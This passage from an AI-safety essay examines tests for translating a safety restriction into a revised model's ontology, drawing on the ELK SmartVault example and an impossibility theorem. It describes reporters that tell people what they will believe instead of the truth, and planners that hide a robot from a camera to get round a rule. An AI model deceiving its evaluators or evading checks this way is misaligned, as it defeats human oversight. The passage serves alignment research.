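The next test needs a map in each direction, and De Blanc's search finds both φ and φ⁻¹. The test translates each state into the other ontology and back, and records the probability of getting the same state again. De Blanc multiplied the matrices for the corridor and got these return probabilities.

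| Start of the round trip | Square 1 | Square 2 | Square 3 | Square 4 | Square 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successor's model | 1 | 0.715 | 0.276 | 0.715 | 1 | 0.741 |
| Parent's model | 1 | 0.851 | 0.856 | 1 | | 0.927 |

De Blanc observes that both products are close to an identity matrix, so a round trip nearly recovers the original information. This holds for the parent's squares and for both ends of the successor's corridor, but not for the successor's middle square. That square comes back as itself with a probability of only 0.276, and is more likely to come back as square 2 (0.360) or square 4 (0.355).

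The average return probability would be a poor pass mark, because it depends mainly on the sizes of the two models. The return probabilities in the two rows must have the same sum, apart from rounding, whatever the maps are, because the diagonals of the matrix products AB and BA always have the same sum. None of the parent's four probabilities can exceed 1, so the successor's five can't add up to more than 4, and even the best possible φ would average at most 0.8. If the successor had 1,000 states, the average could be no higher than 0.004, even if every extra state were harmless detail.

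The round trip needs to preserve the restriction's verdict on each state. It does so for the rule against the right end, where square 5 is still forbidden with probability 1 afterwards and no other square has a probability above 0.001. Square 4 often comes back as square 3, but this does no harm because the rule permits both. The same φ does worse with a rule against the parent's third square. The translated rule forbids the successor's squares with probabilities (0, 0, 0.50, 1, 0) before the round trip and (0, 0.13, 0.49, 0.86, 0) after it. A developer should therefore test each restriction separately, checking both the forbidden states and the permitted states next to them.

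A consistent mistake in φ passes the round-trip check, because φ⁻¹ undoes it. If φ pairs the successor's left end with the parent's right end and φ⁻¹ pairs them back, each end maps back to itself with a probability of 1. The labelled cases would catch that mistake, but not a φ that swaps water and acid in the tank, since the sensors can't tell the two apart.

### Comparing independent translations

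For the third test, two or more translators work separately from the same source record. Software applies their translations to many states and sends a person those where the verdicts differ. The test doesn't require labels, so it can cover states that the parent had no concept for. If two translators read "right end" differently, the alcove will be among the states sent to the person.

Running the same search several times from different random starting points can also help. With the tank, each run would be equally likely to match acid with acid or with water, so ten runs would all agree only about once in 500 attempts. Disagreement between runs would reveal an ambiguity that the labelled cases and the round trip both miss. The person who receives the question would still have to test the liquid, because the recordings don't contain the answer.

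Disagreement between translators is more informative than agreement, because two translators can make the same mistake. Suppose each gives the wrong verdict on 5% of the new states. If their errors are independent, they disagree on 9.5% of the states and are both wrong on 0.25%. If they share four-fifths of their errors, they disagree on 2% and are both wrong on 4%. The person then has fewer questions to answer, but sixteen times as many errors get through. Translators from different developers, working with different recordings, are less likely to share errors, though they still work from the same original rule, including anything misleading in it.

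### New cases from the region the revision opened up

In the test that takes the most work, people label new recordings of states that the successor could not describe before its revision. For the alcove, they could lock the door, let the robot go behind the curtain under supervision, and judge each position by the purpose stated in the source record. If a visit would be dangerous, they could use another machine or a simulation instead of the robot.

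The tests that take less effort can help the developer choose which cases to label. Good candidates are states on which translations disagree, states near the edge of the forbidden region, and states whose verdict changed on the round trip. This selection contains a much higher proportion of hard cases than the successor will normally encounter, so the developer also needs to label a random sample from the new region to estimate the error rate. The developer should add both sets of labels to the source record.

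This is the only one of the four tests that adds new information about what the restriction should cover. It works in the corridor because people can look behind the curtain, but it fails if the people who label a recording can't tell what happened in it.

### When people cannot tell what happened

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) study that situation in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. Their example is the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and actuators that protects a diamond. A learned *predictor* takes the camera's video so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system searches many sequences and carries out one whose predicted video looks good to people. Some sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow, and one of them might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera so that the video still looks fine.

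The predictor can predict that video correctly only if its internal state represents the tampering. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider adding a *reporter*, a second output that uses the same internal state to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People can give reliable answers only for simple situations, so developers would train the reporter on those and hope that it also answers honestly in complicated ones.

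Training might produce a *direct translator*, which converts the predictor's state into human concepts. For example, the predictor might record what is at each point in space, while a person thinks of the diamond as being in the vault, in a robber's pack or out of the country. The direct translator finds the diamond's coordinates and picks the matching description. It plays the same role as φ, with people in place of the parent.

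But training might produce a *human simulator*, which uses only the video and the actions to work out what a person would conclude. In the training cases people reach the right conclusion, so a human simulator gives the same answers as a direct translator. The two differ only when something fools people, and the training data includes no such cases. If some of the labels are wrong, the human simulator scores better than the direct translator, because it reproduces the mistakes.

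A re-translated restriction can go wrong in the same way. Suppose the labels come from people who watch the camera above square 5. The developer wants a rule that forbids the robot from being at the right end, but the translator might produce a rule that forbids any state in which a watcher would *believe* the robot is there. The two rules differ only when something hides the robot, such as a tall trolley parked under the camera. A planner whose goal is to fetch the parcels on square 5 could then do so without breaking the rule about belief, by first moving the trolley under the camera.

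The rule about belief could pass all four tests. It fits the old labels because the watchers were right in those cases. Its verdicts can stay the same through the round trip, since a hidden robot still counts as being somewhere permitted. Translators who work separately from the same labels might all produce it. New labels won't expose it if the people who provide them see a trolley and no robot.

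The Alignment Research Center, which published the work on the SmartVault, later invited proposals for training an honest reporter, received 197, and awarded 32 prizes. Its *ELK prize results* describes the main ideas and gives a counterexample to each. One idea was to train several reporters and require them to agree. The Center replies that this helps only if some of them are already direct translators, and that if training favours human simulators, requiring agreement will tend to favour them too. Sending disagreements to a person would require only one direct translator in the group. Its answer about the trolley would differ from the others', and the person could then look behind the trolley.

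Other proposed checks need no labels. One compares two states that produce the same video, such as one where the real diamond is on the pedestal and one where the camera has been tampered with. A human simulator has to give the same answers for both, whereas a direct translator can tell them apart. But a reporter could also give different answers by using the predictor's state as a source of random numbers and picking any story that fits the video.

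Another proposal is to look for sudden jumps in a translator's answers. Suppose a thief commits a series of robberies, each time raising a screen that shows a false picture of the room. Raising it takes one second the first time, half a second the next, then a quarter, and so on, until by the tenth robbery the screen goes up between two frames of the video. The room is almost the same in the ninth and tenth robberies, so a direct translator's answers should hardly change, but a human simulator switches from "stolen" to "safe". The Alignment Research Center objects that a direct translator might also jump. If the predictor describes the world in sentences, inserting the word "not" barely alters its state but greatly changes what that state means.

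The Center wants methods that work in the worst case, so it rejects any method with a plausible counterexample. A developer checking one φ can use weaker evidence. If the robot stands on square 5 while the trolley moves in front of it a few centimetres at a time, and the verdict flips just as the robot disappears from view, the developer has good reason to reject that translation, though an unchanged verdict would be much weaker evidence for accepting it.

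### An impossibility theorem and its assumptions

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) states the problem as a theorem. It describes the environment as a network of causally connected variables. At one point in the network, an AI agent answers questions about the variables, and an *evaluator*, which may be a person or some other mechanism, judges the answers. An answer is *honest* if it gives the most probable value according to the agent's own model. An *evaluation simulator* instead gives the value that the evaluator considers most probable.

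The theorem also uses the term *distribution*, meaning a version of the environment with particular probabilities. Weather reports from a cold country and a hot one would be two distributions. It makes these assumptions:

- The training objective rewards answers that match the evaluator's best guess.
- The evaluator makes no mistakes on any training distribution.
- The evaluator does make mistakes on at least one distribution outside training.
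- The training strategy is *indifferent* between agents that answer optimally on every training distribution. This means that, for all the developers know, it might produce any of them.

Under these assumptions, training may produce the evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent.

On the training distributions, "say what is most probably true" and "say what the evaluator believes" lead to exactly the same answers. An agent that always says what the evaluator believes therefore answers optimally throughout training, and an indifferent strategy may produce such an agent. On the distribution where the evaluator is wrong, that agent repeats the evaluator's mistake.

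The theorem depends mainly on indifference, and it shows only that training *may* go wrong, without giving a probability. Friedl and colleagues also state the result more broadly, as showing that no strategy based only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent. That holds if developers know of no other influence that would favour honesty. Two agents that behave identically receive identical feedback, but the training algorithm might still be more likely to find one of them, for instance because that agent is simpler.

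A companion theorem gives a stronger result for cases where the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the agent can learn to predict. In almost all environments that meet two technical conditions, every agent that answers optimally is then an evaluation simulator. Suppose glare hides the robot every afternoon, and people wrongly label afternoon recordings from square 5 "permitted". A translation that fits those labels perfectly must permit square 5 in the afternoon. Occasional random mistakes do less damage, because the most likely label is still the right one. A few errors with a common cause therefore deserve more attention in an audit of the source record than a larger number of scattered ones.

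A re-translation procedure might avoid some of these assumptions. The evaluator's mistakes matter only in situations that the successor can reach, and for a narrow physical restriction, people may be able to inspect all of those. People can also improve their instruments to check variables that were previously hidden. Friedl and colleagues give the example of Neptune, which astronomers inferred from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus before Johann Galle observed it through a telescope in September 1846. Similarly, a second camera at floor level would let people see a robot behind a trolley. However, improving instruments gets harder as the successor finds more ways to hide things, and Christiano and colleagues think it would be dangerous to depend on always adding sensors faster than a system can get around them.

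Indifference is another assumption that a developer can try to avoid, by choosing φ on more than its verdicts. De Blanc's criterion, for example, compares the internal structure of two models. A developer could also prevent φ from using the predicted camera image, so that it must rely on the part of the state that represents where the robot is. The Alignment Research Center reviews several proposals of this kind and finds that none is guaranteed to work. In some cases a small part of the predictor's state is enough to work out what people will believe, while the truth depends on a much larger part. These methods may still make a human simulator less likely, which the theorem doesn't rule out.

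The theorem also concerns certainty, which few safety measures provide. If a new translation has a small chance of being an evaluation simulator, a developer can limit the damage by keeping doubtful states closed and inspecting some of the states the rule permits.

Friedl and colleagues also assume that the agent's model contains the same variables as the environment, and that every question refers unambiguously to one of them. This makes the problem easier than it is in re-translation, where a phrase such as "right end" may match two variables or none. They acknowledge that it isn't clear what an honest answer would be when the variable in the question has no counterpart in the agent's model.

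### Could an automatic method come with a guarantee?

A developer might hope for software that extends a concept to new situations and is guaranteed never to make a dangerous mistake. One argument suggests that this would be too good to be true. It imagines a method that takes labelled easy cases and a predictor, and returns a reporter with two properties:

- *Safety*: the reporter never answers "permitted" when the true answer is "forbidden", though it may err in the other direction.
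- *Generalisation*: it answers "permitted" for at least one case outside the easy set.

The developer can add the newly cleared cases to the easy set and run the method again, using a new predictor trained on other sensors if necessary. No reporter clears a forbidden case, so combining their verdicts is also safe. If each run clears a new case while any permitted ones remain uncleared, the process can stop only when it has cleared them all. A few labels from an ordinary corridor would then determine what "right end" means in alcoves, side passages and buildings not yet designed.

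That seems implausible because extending a concept often depends on what people value. For example, a surgical robot might plan to turn a dog's whole body into its mirror image, molecule by molecule. Every organ would look healthy, but the dog would starve because a mirror-image body couldn't live on ordinary food. Mirroring a diamond would do no harm. To rule out mirroring the dog but allow mirroring the diamond, a method would need information about what people want from each, and labels on easy cases don't contain it. So at least one of the premises appears to be false.

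The safety premise is the easiest to doubt, since a finite set of labels can't make anyone completely certain about a new case. With anything less than certainty, the chance of staying safe would soon fall as rounds were added. If each round independently had a 99% chance of being safe, the chance that 100 rounds were all safe would be only 37%. The generalisation premise is also weaker than it seems, because a method could keep clearing the empty corridor at new levels of brightness forever and never reach the alcove. Some cases may have no true answer, because nobody has yet decided whether the rule covers them.

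A simpler argument, which requires no repetition, uses two buildings with identical corridors, alcoves, predictors and labels. In one, the designers wanted to keep the robot off square 5, and in the other they wanted to keep it out of whatever space lies at the very end. The method receives the same inputs in both buildings, so it must return the same verdicts. To be safe in both, it must keep both square 5 and the alcove closed. Without more information, no safe method could do better here than this double ban, which served earlier as a stopgap.

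Taken strictly, though, this argument would rule out all learning from examples, because the designers might always have meant something bizarre, such as "the right end, except on Tuesdays". A guarantee therefore has to be relative to a list of reasonable readings, which people have to draw up or at least approve. The guarantee could then cover only the states that all the readings permit.

### Interpreting the model while it trains

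The tests so far compare a finished revision with an old record, however much has changed in between. Another approach would keep the gap small by interpreting the model as it trains. Interpreters would start early, while the model is simple enough to explain in full. They would record each new concept when it first appeared, along with the training data that produced it, and follow it from version to version.

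The history of a concept can clarify what its final form leaves unclear. If a sixth square appeared in the successor's model just after it trained on the recording of the cleaning machine, an interpreter would have good reason to think the square stands for the space behind the curtain. An interpreter who saw only the finished model would have to work that out from how the square connects to the others. Interpreters also look inside the model, so they don't depend on behaviour alone.

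People couldn't do all this by hand for a large model, so they would need AI assistance, perhaps from a system trained on the judgements of experts in interpreting neural networks. If those experts consistently misread some part of the model, the assistant would learn to misread it too, as we would expect from the theorem about predictable mistakes.

The Alignment Research Center considers a more formal version of the same hope. Developers would train a series of gradually more capable predictors, each with its own reporter, and favour reporters that differ from the previous one in simple ways. For a simple predictor, direct translation may be the easiest way to answer questions, so the series could start with an honest reporter. Updating that reporter slightly for each new predictor should then be a simpler change than switching to one that simulates people.

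An example with invented numbers shows when this would work. Suppose a human simulator would add 300 units of complexity to a reporter, while keeping an honest reporter up to date through the predictor's whole development would add 1,000. If the reporter is updated in a single jump, the human simulator is simpler. Over 100 equal steps, each honest update adds only 10 units, so the honest update is simpler at every step. But if one step introduces a new way of predicting that takes 400 units to translate, the human simulator is simpler at that step.

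The Center's counterexample is of this last kind. It uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to fixed rules. A predictor can calculate each cell separately, or it can track gliders, which are small patterns that travel across the grid. A predictor that works cell by cell might begin to use gliders as well, at first giving them almost no weight in its forecasts. Its predictions would then change smoothly, but an honest reporter would need a complete translation of the glider method as soon as the predictor used it at all. Dividing the step into smaller ones wouldn't help. The reporter might end up translating honestly when the predictor uses cells but simulating people when it uses gliders.

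Small steps remove the part of the problem that comes from gradual change, but not the part that comes from new ways of representing the world. We don't know how large each part is in practice. The directions that researchers measured in OLMo 3 moved unevenly during training, but a rotated direction is only a change of coordinates, which is much easier to follow than a switch from describing the Game of Life in cells to describing it in gliders.

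Small changes can also add up to a large one without failing any check. Suppose each version may move the edge of the forbidden region by up to a centimetre from where the previous version put it. After 100 versions, the edge could be a metre from where it started, and every check would have passed. Measuring each version against the source record instead would keep the total error within a centimetre. The same can happen with splits, where a series of natural-looking steps can end in a reading that the designers never chose.

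A developer who interprets the successor during training would therefore need to compare each version with the previous one, to see what changed and when, and with the source record, to see whether the restriction still has its original effect. When the successor starts to predict in a new way, the developer should treat the change as a new handoff and gate the new method until its translation passes all four tests.
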